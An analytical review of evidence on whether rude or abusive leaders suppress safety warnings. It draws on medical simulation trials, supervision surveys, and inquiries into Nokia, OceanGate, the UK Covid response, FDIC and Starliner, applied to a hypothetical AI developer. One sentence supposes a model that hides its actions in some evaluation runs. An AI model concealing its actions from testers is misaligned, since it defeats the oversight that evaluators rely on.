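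An effect of 12% is still considerable for two short remarks by a stranger. But the trial did not find a 50% effect, so it doesn't support the claim that a harsh executive halves the quality of a company's safety work.

### A rude mother, an impatient surgeon and a hostile greeting

The group's follow-up, *Rudeness and Medical Team Performance* (2017), tested 39 neonatal teams, with the insult now coming from the baby's mother. According to JournalFeed's *Rudeness Impacts Team Performance* (2017), she said that the family should have gone to a better hospital, one that did not practise "Third World medicine". Teams that heard her rude comments averaged 3.81 for treatment and 4.04 for teamwork, compared with 4.31 and 4.43 for teams that heard neutral comments.

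Two other groups of teams also heard the mother but received a remedy. One group played a computer game for 20 minutes beforehand, and the other wrote about the incident afterwards. BLOOM (2017) says the game showed angry and happy faces and gave feedback that made players less sensitive to negative emotion. The game prevented most of the harm, but the writing had no significant effect. The 39 teams were split among four conditions, so each had only about ten teams, and the game needs a larger test before anyone relies on it. The game also treats the people who suffer the rudeness rather than the person who is rude. That makes sense when the rude person is a distressed parent, whom a hospital cannot select or train, but it makes much less sense when the rude person is an executive.

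A mother cannot demote a doctor, so doctors' fear for their careers cannot explain the harm her rudeness did. The harm fits the theory that rudeness distracts people, which is also the explanation Riskin gave in an interview with Holland Bloorview, a Canadian children's hospital.

A trial at three American academic medical centres also tested the effect of a rude senior colleague on 76 anaesthesia residents, who are doctors training in the specialty. The residents handled a case of hidden bleeding during keyhole surgery, with an actor playing the surgeon as either courteous or impatient. The impatient surgeon did not scream, swear or threaten, and five anaesthetists who reviewed the script agreed that a resident would very likely meet such a person in training. Nine videos were too poor to grade. Among the remaining residents, 31 of 34 (91%) with the courteous surgeon performed at the level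 expected of them, compared with 21 of 33 (64%) with the impatient one. Residents with the impatient surgeon also got lower ratings for vigilance and communication.

About 65% of these residents said the surgeon had made them perform worse. Yet they rated their own performance about the same as the other group did. People may know that a harsh colleague affects them and still underestimate how much, which is a reason to be cautious about surveys that ask staff to judge the damage themselves.

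Results have not always been so consistent. *Interventions to Address Clinical Incivility in Nursing*, a systematic review, describes a 2020 trial by Johnson and colleagues in which an actor was briefly uncivil to nurses before they had to resuscitate a simulated patient. The 58 nurses worked in teams of two to four, which means there were between 15 and 29 teams. Nurses who had met the uncivil actor did not differ significantly from the others in overall resuscitation performance, teamwork or thinking. But 66% of their teams made a serious error, giving two shocks against protocol, while none of the other teams did. With so few teams and several outcomes measured, that difference could be chance, or it could be a real danger that average scores don't show.

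### Distraction, revenge and selfishness

Psychologists had found similar effects in students before anyone tested doctors. *Does Rudeness Really Matter?* (Porath and Erez, 2007) reports three experiments. In one, the experimenter reacted to a latecomer by complaining that the university's undergraduates were always late and unprofessional. In another, a professor with no apparent connection to the experiment snapped "Can't you read?" at students who had come to the wrong room. In the last, students only imagined such an incident and wrote a story about it. Students in all three experiments then solved anagrams and listed uses for a brick.

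| Who was rude | Anagrams solved, neutral | Anagrams solved, rude | Uses for a brick, neutral | Uses for a brick, rude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experimenter | 5.0 | 3.8 | 11.8 | 8.5 |
| Unconnected professor | 5.2 | 3.2 | 11.0 | 7.0 |
| Imagined person | 6.0 | 4.5 | 10.5 | 8.4 |

Popular accounts also inflated these results. In an article for the British Psychological Society, the researchers wrote that the insulted students in the first experiment did 33% worse on anagrams and had 39% fewer creative ideas. Based on the averages in the paper, the insulted students solved 25% fewer anagrams and listed 28% fewer uses. You get the higher figures if you divide each gap by the insulted group's score, but the correct divisor is the neutral group's score.

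The students whom the professor had scolded were also less helpful to the experimenter, who had done nothing to them. When the experimenter dropped some books, 24% of them picked up at least one, compared with 73% of students who had met a civil professor. If this carries over to companies, an executive's outburst could make a tester less willing to help the safety team with unassigned work, such as spending a day trying to reproduce a problem.

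Porath and Erez tested three explanations for the effect and found the most support for disrupted thinking. Neither bad mood nor a wish for revenge accounted for it, although students who had met the rude professor did report a stronger wish for revenge. Students who had imagined a rude incident remembered 11 of 15 word pairs, compared with 13 in the neutral group. When the researchers controlled for memory, the gap in anagrams solved shrank from 1.4 to 0.9 and was no longer statistically significant. They described this as full mediation, but more than half of the gap remained. They also tested memory after the anagrams, so the order of the tests does not show that poorer memory caused students to solve fewer anagrams.

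The University of Florida's *Rude work behavior hurts job performance of observers as well as victims* (2009) reports experiments in which students who saw another person treated rudely solved fewer anagrams, recalled less and were less willing to volunteer for another study. In the invented case, sixty colleagues watched the executive shout at one manager, so most of the damage could have been to people other than the target.

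Gale, Erez and colleagues (2024), in *Rudeness and Team Performance*, proposed that rudeness makes people more selfish. They measured social value orientation, the weight that someone gives to other people's outcomes compared with their own. In one experiment, 360 participants encountered a rude or neutral leader, co-worker or customer. A rude leader lowered the average score from 30.3 to 25.5, and rude co-workers and customers lowered it by about as much. In the inequality for deciding whether to speak, this would reduce B, the value that the speaker puts on a benefit that mostly goes to others. A rude leader could therefore make people less likely to report a safety concern even if they weren't afraid.

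The same paper contains a partial replication outside medicine. UF Health's *Workplace rudeness can be deadly* reports that 40 teams built bridges from newspaper and tape, and some of them heard rude comments. Lighter bridges counted as better, and teams that heard the comments built bridges that were 56% heavier on average. The paper's medical simulation is very probably the 2015 trial analysed again. Both have 24 teams split 13 and 11, a baby of the same age with the same illness, and several of the same researchers, so counting the simulation as an independent success would probably count the same teams twice.

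### From a few minutes in a simulator to years under one boss

Several of these experiments appear in arguments about harsh leaders even though no leader was harsh in them.

| Experiment | Who was rude or discouraging | Power over the participants | Measured challenges to a superior? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barzallo Salazar and colleagues | Senior surgeon | In charge of the operation | Yes |
| Friedman and colleagues | Consultant anaesthetist | Senior in the trainees' own field | Yes |
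| Anaesthesia residents with hidden bleeding | Surgeon | Senior, but in another specialty | Only within a general communication score |
| Riskin and colleagues | Visiting foreign expert | Observer for an hour | No |
| Follow-up with 39 teams | Baby's mother | None | No |
| Porath and Erez | Experimenter, stranger or imagined person | Ran the session, or none | No |

Riskin and colleagues argued that the source of rudeness hardly matters, and cited earlier student experiments in support. The 2024 comparison of leaders, co-workers and customers supports this claim for selfishness. It cannot show whether the source matters for safety reports, because leaders differ from rude customers mainly in their power to end someone's career, and nobody in an online experiment has that power.

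The experiments justify the claim that a single short episode of rudeness can cause people to think less clearly and share less information in the minutes that follow. Participants were randomly assigned to meet the rude person or not, most of the medical trials used judges who did not know which group they were rating, and the harm appeared among both doctors and students and in several kinds of task. The evidence for the narrower claim that a superior's manner stops people from objecting to an error is one strong result from an experiment without a neutral group and one inconclusive result from a small trial.

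These experiments exposed people to harshness for only minutes, and years under the same boss could do more harm or less. Riskin and colleagues suspected that it would do more, since an insult might hurt more if it came from a colleague, lasted longer and was aimed at the person. People who have watched a boss for years also know which subjects bring on an outburst, and can avoid raising them. On the other hand, they may have stopped taking the shouting seriously or found a colleague who can carry bad news safely, and the staff who minded most may have left. Researchers could not ethically assign employees to a bully for years, so the evidence on lasting harshness has to come from questionnaires and field studies, which have difficulty telling cause from coincidence.

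Safety reports at an AI developer also tend to be written, so a tester can wait a day, calm down and ask a friend to read the draft, whereas a surgeon's assistant has seconds to object. Distraction should therefore harm a report less than a resuscitation, although it could still make the tester miss the strange runs in the first place. A delay need not reduce fear, because it also gives the tester time to remember the spring launch, soften the wording and decide that the result can wait. If so, the experiments have most carefully measured distraction, which matters less than fear for written reports.

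The participants' positions also differ. The students received course credit and could not lose a job over anything they did in the session. Medical trainees need the goodwill of senior doctors to advance and cannot easily move to another hospital mid-training. An AI researcher may have outside offers, which make leaving easier, and unvested shares, which are a reason to stay. No simulator study has yet given participants anything comparable to lose.

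## Surveys and field studies of harsh supervisors and silent staff

Surveys and field studies cover employees who have worked for the same boss for years and could lose their jobs. In many of the surveys, though, the same employee described both the boss's conduct and their own silence.

### Fifteen questions about a boss

Most research on harsh supervisors relies on Tepper's questionnaire, in which employees rate how often their supervisor does each of 15 things. These include ridicule, public put-downs, broken promises and blaming the employee to escape embarrassment (QIC-WD). Employees don't have to decide whether their boss is abusive, but some items, such as whether the boss is rude, still leave a lot to interpretation.

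The items cover how the supervisor treats "me", which is a drawback for studying safety reports. The tester in the invented case hedged because an executive had shouted at somebody else. On this questionnaire, the tester would give the team lead a low score, because the lead was reasonable, and would not rate the executive.

Tepper (2000) found in *Consequences of abusive supervision* that employees who saw their supervisors as more abusive were more likely to quit. Those who stayed were less satisfied and more distressed, and scored higher on continuance commitment, the feeling that they would lose too much by leaving. Unvested shares would produce the same feeling. Later surveys of current staff also miss everyone whom a harsh boss has already driven out.

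Researchers usually express the link between harsh bosses and silence as a correlation, which is 0 when two things are unrelated and 1 when they rise together perfectly. Suppose 200 employees are divided into the 100 with the harsher bosses and the 100 with the milder ones. With a correlation of 0, the more silent half of the 200 would include 50 people from each group. With a correlation of 0.1, it would include about 53 people with harsher bosses and 47 with milder ones, and with 0.5, about 67 and 33, provided that the scores for harshness and silence both follow a bell curve.

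Lai, Zhu and Jian (2020), in *The Relationship Between Abusive Supervision and Employee Silence*, combined 21 samples totalling 6,692 people and found a substantial average correlation of 0.375 between the two. If employees were divided into two equal groups by how harsh their bosses were, about 62% of the group with harsher bosses would be in the more silent half of all employees, compared with 38% of the other group. The size of the correlation depended on which questionnaires the studies used. They concluded that publication bias was not a problem because different types of publication gave similar results, but that comparison cannot detect studies that nobody wrote up.

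Zhang and Liao's larger meta-analysis, *Consequences of abusive supervision* (2015), covered 119 samples and 35,239 people. It found that abusive supervision was related to employees' attitudes, well-being, behaviour and performance, but the strength of these relationships varied with employees' age, their time with the supervisor, and the study design. QIC-WD cites a 2017 meta-analysis by Mackey and colleagues in which abusive supervision was moderately associated with less voluntary helping and strongly associated with misconduct at work. Helping and misconduct are both different from reporting a danger, and employees in the pooled studies could have been silent about anything from a faulty product to an unfair rota.

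KLU's *When supervisors engage in abusive supervision* describes a study in which employees who suffered verbal or emotional abuse often blamed themselves and then helped their managers more. A manager would see their effort and goodwill and have little reason to suspect that they were holding back concerns. But extra help with a launch doesn't show that employees would also say the launch should wait.

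### Openness, rank and fear

Other researchers have studied how leaders encourage staff to raise concerns. In 2007 James Detert and Ethan Burris published a study of 3,149 employees and 223 managers at a restaurant chain. Employees spoke up more when they thought their manager was open to ideas, and openness predicted this more consistently than an inspiring leadership style did. Psychological safety partly explained the link. Managers' behaviour mattered most for the best-performing employees, so a manager who isn't open to ideas may miss the most useful ones.

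Ingrid Nembhard and Amy Edmondson (2006) studied 23 neonatal intensive care units, where doctors rank well above nurses and therapists. People in higher-ranking professions generally felt safer speaking up. The gap was smaller in units whose leaders invited and appreciated contributions from everyone. Courtesy alone may do little to get junior staff to speak up, while asking them to may work. The trial with the encouraging surgeon left that possibility open, and both this study and the restaurant study fit it.

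Christian Kiewitz and colleagues (2016) examined fear of abusive supervisors in three studies, using data from different sources and several points in time. Employees who saw their supervisor as abusive were more afraid of that supervisor, and more fearful employees tended to keep quiet to protect themselves. The pattern was stronger among unassertive people and those who felt that fear pervaded their workplace. The researchers also linked this defensive silence to abuse measured later, which raises the possibility that silence encourages a harsh boss instead of placating one.

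### One respondent, two answers

Survey reports of a boss's harshness can correlate with reports of staff silence even if no boss has silenced anyone, because an employee's unhappiness can affect both. An unhappy employee may remember every slight from the boss and also say that they keep their concerns to themselves, while a cheerful colleague under the same boss reports neither.

If general unhappiness correlates at an illustrative 0.5 with both ratings of the boss and self-reported silence, it creates a correlation of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 between the two. Removing the influence of unhappiness from an observed 0.375 would leave about 0.17, which means 55 and 45 people in the more silent half instead of 62 and 38. If unhappiness partly results from the boss's conduct, removing all of it also removes some of the real effect.

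Employees' personalities correlate with how abusive they rate their supervisors. QIC-WD reports that the employee traits most strongly connected with abusive supervision are narcissism and a tendency towards negative emotion. *How to Deal With a Difficult Boss* cites a study in which followers with low self-esteem saw their leaders as more abusive. Such traits might affect how employees perceive their supervisors, or might provoke worse treatment. *Being suspicious in the workplace* points out that followers who perceive abuse suffer even if they are not entirely right. Similarly, a tester who wrongly thinks an executive is hostile will still soften a safety report, though replacing the executive would not help that tester much.

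Silence may also lead to harshness, because a boss may lose patience with someone who misses deadlines or hides problems. Route Fifty's *Abusive Bosses Often Blame Workers for Poor Performance* (2022), written by researchers in the field, acknowledges earlier work suggesting that poor performance provokes abuse. The researchers suspected that supervisors' misjudgement was partly to blame, because people tend to attribute bad outcomes to character and overlook circumstances. One of their two studies examined this by matching 189 employees with their supervisors. If they are right, a boss may shout at a tester for being slow when the delay comes from a queue for computers.

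Severe abuse is also too rare for most surveys to measure well. QIC-WD puts the share of employees with an abusive supervisor at about 10%, while Route Fifty reports that one in seven American workers feel their manager is hostile towards them. The samples that Lai and colleagues combined had about 320 people on average. At a rate of 10%, each would include about 32 people with an abusive boss, and only a few whose boss humiliated them every week. The correlation therefore mostly reflects the difference between bosses who never do these things and bosses who occasionally do. Nobody can safely extend it to an executive who shouts daily, because silence might increase steeply with more abuse or might already have reached its limit.

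Researchers have tried to address these problems by separating the measurements. In a time-lagged study, they ask employees about the boss in, say, March and about their own silence in May. This prevents one bad day from affecting both answers, but a person who is gloomy in March is often still gloomy in May. In a multi-source study, someone else, usually the manager, rates how often the employee speaks up. This works for measuring voice but not silence, because managers cannot count concerns they never heard. A hostile manager might also give a disliked employee an unfairly low score.

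A better design would average several colleagues' ratings of the same boss and compare the result with the silence of an employee who was not among the raters. That way, one employee's temperament could not drive both measures. This design would still not rule out deadline pressure as an explanation, since a whole team faces the same launch date.

Across many samples, people who see their boss as hostile say they withhold more, and randomised trials with rude or discouraging seniors suggest that the boss's conduct contributes to this. But the figure of 0.375 probably overstates that contribution, and the surveys can't be used to work out by how much.

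### Complaints about surgeons and their patients' complications

Cooper, Spain and colleagues (2019), in *Association of Coworker Reports About Unprofessional Behavior by Surgeons With Surgical Complications*, used hospital records rather than a survey. They examined operations on 13,653 patients by 202 surgeons at two American academic medical centres between 2012 and 2016. For each patient, they counted how many times co-workers had reported the surgeon for unprofessional behaviour in the three years before the operation, then checked whether the patient had a complication, such as an infection or a stroke, within 30 days after it.

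| Reports about the surgeon | Patients | Patients with a complication | Adjusted complication rate, compared with no reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8,916 | 10.7% | – |
| One to three | 2,650 | 12.6% | 14.3% higher |
| Four or more | 2,087 | 14.1% | 11.9% higher |

Surgeons with more reports also had sicker patients. Of the patients whose surgeon had four or more reports, 55.5% had a severe illness, compared with 47.0% of those whose surgeon had none. After the researchers adjusted for differences in patients and operations, complication rates no longer rose steadily with the number of reports, and surgeons with four or more reports did no worse than those with one to three. The adjusted increases are relative, and on a base of 10.7% they amount to one or two extra patients with complications in every hundred.

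The adjusted result was borderline statistically significant (p = 0.05). For surgeons with four or more reports, the range of plausible values included no increase. The regression also used the patient as its unit of analysis, but patients of the same surgeon share that surgeon's skill, so the true uncertainty is probably greater.

The paper also has a chart, labelled as adjusted, that gives a larger figure, an estimated risk 31.7% higher for patients whose surgeons had four or more reports. But that is also the relative difference between the unadjusted rates of 14.1% and 10.7%, and the paper's figure of 18.1% for one to three reports matches the unadjusted rates in the same way. Both numbers therefore seem to include the effect of having sicker patients, so the study's smaller figures are the better ones to quote.

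Even those do not isolate a harsh manner, because co-workers' reports covered unsafe care, dishonesty and neglect of duties as well as disrespect. One report described a doctor who wiped the lens of a scope on the bedsheets and then used it on the patient. A surgeon like that could cause infections without intimidating anyone. The researchers also did not measure whether nurses kept quiet during the operations, which is the step that would connect a surgeon's temper to a patient's infection. They say that the study does not demonstrate causation.

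The count of reports also depends on staff daring to file them, and Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that many incidents may go unreported. The most frightening surgeons might therefore be grouped with those who have no reports, which would make the comparison understate the harm. An AI developer that counted complaints about its executives would have the same problem.

### Nokia's smartphones

At the end of 2007, half of all smartphones sold worldwide were Nokias. By the autumn of 2010, the company had still not produced a match for Apple's iPhone and had replaced its chief executive. Microsoft later bought its phone business. In *Distributed Attention and Shared Emotions in the Innovation Process*, Vuori and Huy (2016) attributed part of this failure to fear. Nokia is the closest parallel to an AI developer among the companies in studies of harsh leaders, because it was a technology company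 racing its rivals and its executives relied on others to tell them how the software was coming along.

The researchers conducted 76 interviews between late 2012 and early 2014 with top managers, middle managers, engineers and outside experts. Many interviewees brought up the temper of the company's chairman, who had been chief executive until 2006. They alleged that he shouted at people "at the top of his lungs", once in front of 15 vice presidents. Another executive reportedly pounded a table so hard that fruit flew off. Most interviewees had experienced such behaviour or heard stories about it. These are recollections from anonymous interviewees, and the paper includes no reply to them from the chairman. One top manager said he had sensed people's fear but had not adequately realised what it would lead to.

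Top managers feared competitors and investors and responded by demanding faster work, while middle managers feared their superiors and each other. The middle managers worried about losing their reputations, projects or jobs. Frequent reorganisations made this worse, as some had to reapply for their own positions. Few of them feared Apple, and several had dismissed the iPhone because it lacked 3G.

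They mostly withheld news of delays and faults. One manager knew that the deadline for a critical part was unrealistic, felt his heart race at the thought of saying so, and kept quiet. A software unit hid an expected delay because it thought another unit would have to admit to one first. A supervisor told a subordinate to move the points on a chart before executives saw it. Others hid poor usability test results or staged demonstrations to fake progress. A top manager recalled that people always said phones were a month or two from completion when they were actually a year or two late. Because executives thought the phones were nearly ready, they never began improvements that would have taken six months.

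Warnings also failed for reasons other than fear. A software manager said that when he refused impossible requests, somebody else always agreed to them and his own responsibilities shrank. One veteran who had earned millions of euros confronted top managers directly, and a colleague said they sidelined him. In the earlier inequality, his wealth made the penalty for speaking small, but the chance of changing a decision was also small. Most of his colleagues had no comparable employer to move to in Finland, whereas AI researchers often have one.

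To guard against distorted memories, Vuori and Huy asked people at different levels about the same events and checked their accounts against internal documents. A former employee had also described an "atmosphere of fear" in a book written in 2008, well before the company gave up on its software. The researchers presented their explanation to 23 interviewees, and 21 agreed with it. They also sent a summary to 331 people who had been managers at the time, asking especially for disagreement. Only 37 replied, and 34 of them confirmed the main findings. Managers looking back on a famous failure might also prefer to say they had been frightened rather than wrong about the iPhone.

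In an article on Paul Writer, the two researchers reject the three usual explanations of Nokia's fall: inferior technology, complacency, and leaders who did not see the iPhone coming. They have good evidence against the third, since Nokia knew about the iPhone roughly a year in advance and the chief executive brought up touch screens at every executive meeting. Their own interviews give more support to the first two. Managers described Nokia's main operating system as antiquated and endlessly patched, and a consultant called the company one of the most arrogant he had dealt with. The researchers do not claim that fear was the sole cause, and they could not measure how much it contributed by studying a single company.

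Shouting, impossible deadlines and threats to people's jobs also occurred together at Nokia. One top manager recalled that when someone said something couldn't be done, the question became whether to replace that person. An executive team that set the same deadlines and made the same threats courteously would probably have received much the same reports.

Apple's success suggests that harshness alone does not explain Nokia's fall. As the researchers note, Steve Jobs also had a reputation for frightening his managers, yet Apple built the iPhone. They suggest that Jobs knew the technology too well for his frightened managers to mislead him, whereas Nokia's top managers admitted they had no real software expertise. This is speculation about one other company, but it implies that harsh leaders lose most when they cannot check what they hear. Many executives at AI developers have technical backgrounds,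 but they cannot check a model as easily as Jobs could judge a phone's display by looking at it. Nobody can tell from trying out a model for an afternoon that it hides its actions in three runs out of forty.

The same researchers later studied how Nokia became a network equipment company, in *Regulating Top Managers' Emotions during Strategy Making* (2022). According to *Nokia had to weed out a culture of fear* (2018), an early account of the results, the board increased trust by enforcing new norms for its conversations with top managers, and had them develop many options instead of defending one plan. But Nokia changed its chief executive and its main business in the same years, so its recovery cannot show how much the new norms alone achieved.

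## What official inquiries into crises and accidents recorded about leaders' conduct

Official investigators can examine a single failure far more closely than a survey can. They read emails, question witnesses, often under oath, and trace a warning from the person who raised it to the decision it should have changed. Their reports are therefore the best evidence on whether a concern changes a decision, which is the last step of the claim about abrasive leadership.

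### Dismissals at OceanGate

OceanGate took paying passengers to the wreck of the Titanic in the Titan, a submersible with a carbon-fibre hull. On 18 June 2023 the Titan imploded and killed all five people on board, including the company's chief executive, Stockton Rush, who was piloting it. The US Coast Guard's *Report of the Marine Board of Investigation* (2025) lists eight main causes. Seven concern how OceanGate designed, tested, monitored and looked after the hull. The other is that the company used dismissals, and the threat of more, to discourage staff and contractors from raising safety concerns.

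The best-documented dismissal is that of David Lochridge, OceanGate's director of marine operations. In January 2018 he inspected the newly built submersible, listed 26 components that needed correction or further attention, and wrote that nobody should use it in trials until the company had dealt with them. The next day he argued for more hull testing in a two-hour meeting with Rush and other managers, which Rush recorded. In the recording, Rush said he had hired Lochridge for his careful approach to safety, but that Lochridge's idea of the correct way to work was now "fundamentally opposite" to his own. *OceanGate Titan*, a commentary by the safety consultancy Aerossurance, also quotes Rush as saying that "there has to be some confidence in senior management".

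OceanGate fired Lochridge four days later. The company wrote in the dismissal letter that the two men were at an impasse. Lochridge complained to the federal workplace safety agency that the firing was retaliation, and OceanGate sued him, alleging that he had shared confidential information with the agency. The agency's investigator had a backlog and never began the investigation. Lochridge withdrew the complaint that December, worn down by the legal fight.

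This was a severe penalty for raising a concern, but OceanGate delivered it in polite language. The US Coast Guard records harsher treatment elsewhere in the company, where managers belittled technical staff who raised concerns. In 2017, an employee who was also a Coast Guard reservist warned about breaches of regulations. The employee said Rush replied that he could "buy a congressman" if the Coast Guard became a problem. In 2022, a director told a contractor who had raised several safety concerns that she had a bad attitude and lacked "an explorer mindset". OceanGate sent her home before her contract ended.

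People kept objecting after Lochridge's dismissal. In spring 2019 the director of engineering refused to approve that summer's dives to the Titanic. He testified that the hull was flexing too much and that alarms pointed to structural damage. Rush scheduled more test dives, and in May a pilot who shone a flashlight behind the hull's lining found a crack about four feet long. OceanGate eventually scrapped the hull. The engineer's refusal may have saved lives, but the company dismissed him soon afterwards. He testified that Rush told him two board members wanted somebody to take responsibility, and that it wasn't going to be Rush. Investigators could not get Rush's account because he had died.

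The implosion only partly supports Lochridge's concerns, although Aerossurance writes that it proved them right. He had inspected the first hull, and the one that imploded was a replacement built in 2021. But his demand for proper testing applied to both hulls. OceanGate took the second hull on only 11 test dives, none deeper than 170 metres, before sending it to the Titanic at 3,840 metres.

The most important warning about the second hull came in July 2022, when people on board heard a loud bang as the Titan neared the surface. On later dives, the sensors showed that the hull was responding differently to pressure, but OceanGate never analysed these readings properly. The contractor whom OceanGate sent home had passed on passengers' concerns about the bang.

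The company had received warnings but lacked someone able and willing to act on them. The US Coast Guard found that Rush left the post of director of engineering vacant for the 2023 season, so nobody in that role could block the expedition as the first director had done in 2019. Many experienced employees had resigned or been pushed out, leaving contractors and junior staff who knew little of the submersible's history and lacked the seniority to challenge Rush. Retaliation did the most damage here by emptying the posts from which someone could have refused, and a survey of frightened employees would not detect that.

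The loss of the Titan also has strong explanations other than Rush's abrasiveness. OceanGate was nearly out of money, and Rush advanced it $1.85 million between June 2022 and May 2023. The company left the Titan in a Canadian car park for most of the winter, through repeated freezes and thaws, after failing to answer a quote of $1,750 for a cover. It then hired a cheaper support ship, which had to tow the submersible and made maintenance at sea nearly impossible. Few of its engineers had ever designed for such depths, and the law on novel submersibles was weak. The NTSB's *Hull Failure and Implosion of Submersible Titan* (2025), a separate report by the US transport safety agency, also lists an inadequate engineering process as a safety issue. Rush trusted the hull enough to dive in it himself, and a gentler chief executive with the same confidence and debts might well have made the same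 dive.

### Loud voices in Downing Street

Heather Hallett chairs the United Kingdom's official Covid-19 inquiry. Her *Module 2, 2A, 2B, 2C Report* (Hallett, 2025) examined how the country's four governments made decisions during the pandemic and found a "toxic and chaotic" culture at the centre of the UK government. Much of the criticism concerns the prime minister, Boris Johnson, and his adviser Dominic Cummings. Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry* quotes findings that Cummings made decisions that were Johnson's to make, and that Johnson was "content" with this and did not try to restrain him. The inquiry added that Cummings was not solely responsible for the culture. Newswav's *Covid inquiry latest* reports that Michael Gove, a senior minister at the time, apologised for the government's mistakes but defended the culture in Johnson's office.

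According to The Independent, Hallett concluded that Johnson had reinforced a culture in which "the loudest voices prevailed" and colleagues' views, particularly women's, were often ignored. She found that decisions suffered as a result. Some colleagues spoke up and were ignored, so a count of how often staff voiced concerns could have made the office look healthy.

In May 2020 two senior officials, Martin Reynolds and Helen MacNamara, asked more than 45 people who worked closely with Downing Street how to support the prime minister better. Many of them mentioned junior women being talked over or ignored, and the two officials found that the office tolerated bad behaviour from senior leaders, according to the John O'Groat Journal's *Report into No 10 culture during pandemic found female staff ‘talked over’*. The officials carried out their review three and a half years before the inquiry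 heard about it, so hindsight cannot have shaped what people told them.

The Covid inquiry's modelling suggests that a lockdown on 16 March 2020, about a week before the actual one, would have halved deaths in the first wave, according to The Week's *Five things we learned from the Covid Inquiry report*. In England that would have meant more than 20,000 fewer deaths. This is an estimate of the effect of the delay, and nobody has worked out how many days of the delay resulted from a culture in which people were shouted down.

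There is good reason to think that much of the delay in the UK's response to Covid-19 did not result from Downing Street's culture. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations* (2025) reports that the response of all four governments was often "too little, too late", although Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland had different leaders and offices. This comparison does not fully clear Downing Street's culture of blame, because the inquiry also found that the other three governments relied too heavily on the UK government to lead. They may have been late partly because they copied London.

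Ministers also had access to expert advice. The inquiry's summary, reprinted in East Devon Watch's *Covid Inquiry* (2025), praises the government's scientific advisory group for producing high-quality advice at extreme speed, although the group recruited through existing networks and had no system for ensuring a wide enough range of expertise. According to The Week, the cabinet held no meetings over the half-term break in February 2020. Johnson also left others to chair the emergency committee all month, so he could not intimidate anyone at those meetings, but he did not hear what they said either.

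The inquiry also found that the health secretary, Matt Hancock, gave unjustified assurances and that his department's top official, Chris Wormald, failed to correct them, according to a second Civil Service World article. Hancock had a reputation among senior officials for promising too much. Colleagues who believe a problem is under control have no reason to raise it, even if they feel safe speaking up.

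### A bank regulator's chairman

The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) insures deposits at American banks and supervises many of them. Its chairman needs to know early when a bank is in trouble, so a chairman with a temper could be dangerous, as an AI executive with one could be, because staff might hesitate to report problems. After press reports of misconduct at the agency, its board hired the law firm Cleary Gottlieb to investigate, and the firm's findings came out in May 2024.

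A review of misconduct at the US Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) recorded complaints that its chairman, Martin Gruenberg, lost his temper with staff. Insurance Journal's *US Probe Finds Widespread Sexual Misconduct at FDIC* (2024) reports that Gruenberg told the reviewers he did not recall ever acting inappropriately. Some employees described good experiences with him and considered his manner "prosecutorial". He apologised to staff for any shortcomings and promised to carry out the recommendations.

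A chairman described as "prosecutorial" could be a bully or a conscientious regulator. He may cross-examine staff about a shaky bank only because he is applying a high standard. The description doesn't show what staff think he will do to them, and that determines whether they tell him about the next shaky bank sooner or later.

McKernan (2024), a Republican member of the agency's board, told Congress that the review described a cycle of deepening fear and distrust among employees. He blamed the agency, which he said too often moved or even promoted wrongdoers to avoid the publicity and cost of disciplining them. Staff who see a harasser promoted learn that complaining is dangerous and useless. But these employees feared reporting colleagues' misconduct, and an employee who hides a grievance about a manager may still report a failing bank at once.

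This review was poorly placed to settle whether staff also hesitated to bring Gruenberg bad news about banks. *Joint Written Testimony of Joon H. Kim and Abena Mainoo* (Kim and Mainoo, 2024) describes a remit that covered harassment, other misconduct between colleagues and the agency's culture, but did not include tracing warnings about particular banks up to the chairman. Even if every employee had testified to hesitating, showing that a warning was delayed would still require identifying a bank, the date on which staff knew of its problems and the later date on which Gruenberg learned of them.

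Republicans on the House Financial Services Committee also used the case politically. They published a staff report that called for undoing "years of damage to morale and culture", and some of them introduced a resolution demanding Gruenberg's removal. According to *FDIC issues third-party report on misconduct at the agency*, published by the bankers' association ICBA, the reviewers were not asked to judge whether he should leave his post and did not do so.

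### Shouting over Starliner

In 2024 Boeing's Starliner capsule carried two NASA astronauts to the International Space Station for a stay of about a week. The capsule developed faults, and NASA and Boeing argued over whether it could bring them back safely. They came home on a SpaceX craft after nine months. NASA appointed a team to investigate and published the team's findings in 2026.

The Starliner investigators recorded hostile meetings. Roulette, writing for Reuters, reports that they described "unprofessional behavior" and yelling matches between NASA and Boeing officials over the crew's return. Astronomy's *NASA report declares Starliner incident a type A mishap* quotes interviews in which one witness called it "probably the ugliest environment that I've been in". Others described people berating safety engineers on muted microphones and said dissenting views were ignored.

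Even so, NASA sided with those urging caution, decided that Starliner was not safe enough, and brought the capsule back without its crew. Hostility may have delayed that decision or driven some people out of the discussion, but it did not prevent the decision. NASA also had another spacecraft available, which made caution much easier to choose than if Starliner had been the only way home.

Flying the crew in the first place was the more serious mistake, and the later quarrel over their return cannot have caused it. Tests had shown even before an uncrewed flight in 2019 that the thrusters might get hotter than their approved limits. Pressure to launch is a likelier cause. The Space Review quotes NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, as saying that witnesses routinely believed the programme's managers "could only succeed if Starliner launched". Managers under that pressure have a reason to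 accept a doubtful capsule and, later, to lose their tempers with anyone who doubts it.

Much of the shouting was also between Boeing and NASA, and neither was simply the other's boss. Investigators quoted by Houston Press described "unclear roles", chaotic meeting schedules and mistrust between the teams. According to Scientific American, staff from outside Boeing and NASA's own programme felt especially excluded and complained that they could not see enough of the data. Even when meetings are friendly, people need the data to write a convincing objection.

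### An admiral who could check

Admiral Hyman Rickover's programme is evidence that harsh leaders do not always keep bad news away. Rickover ran the US Navy's nuclear propulsion programme for more than three decades, until 1982. His job interviews were notorious. In *Rickover Recollections*, Captain Eugene Holler remembers one that lasted about 17 seconds. Paul Schratz, himself a retired naval officer, titled a 1983 essay on him *Admiral Rickover and the Cult of Personality*. Yet according to Yang's *How Hyman Rickover Built the Nuclear Navy*, the Navy has built at least one small reactor every year since the 1950s and has run them safely for decades.

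The programme also became known for welcoming bad news. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board, which investigated the loss of a space shuttle in 2003, presented it as a model for NASA. The board wrote that the programme encouraged minority opinions and bad news, and that when nobody disagreed, managers had to examine the matter critically themselves. Rickover had left 21 years earlier, so this is better evidence about the institution he left behind than about how he behaved in meetings.

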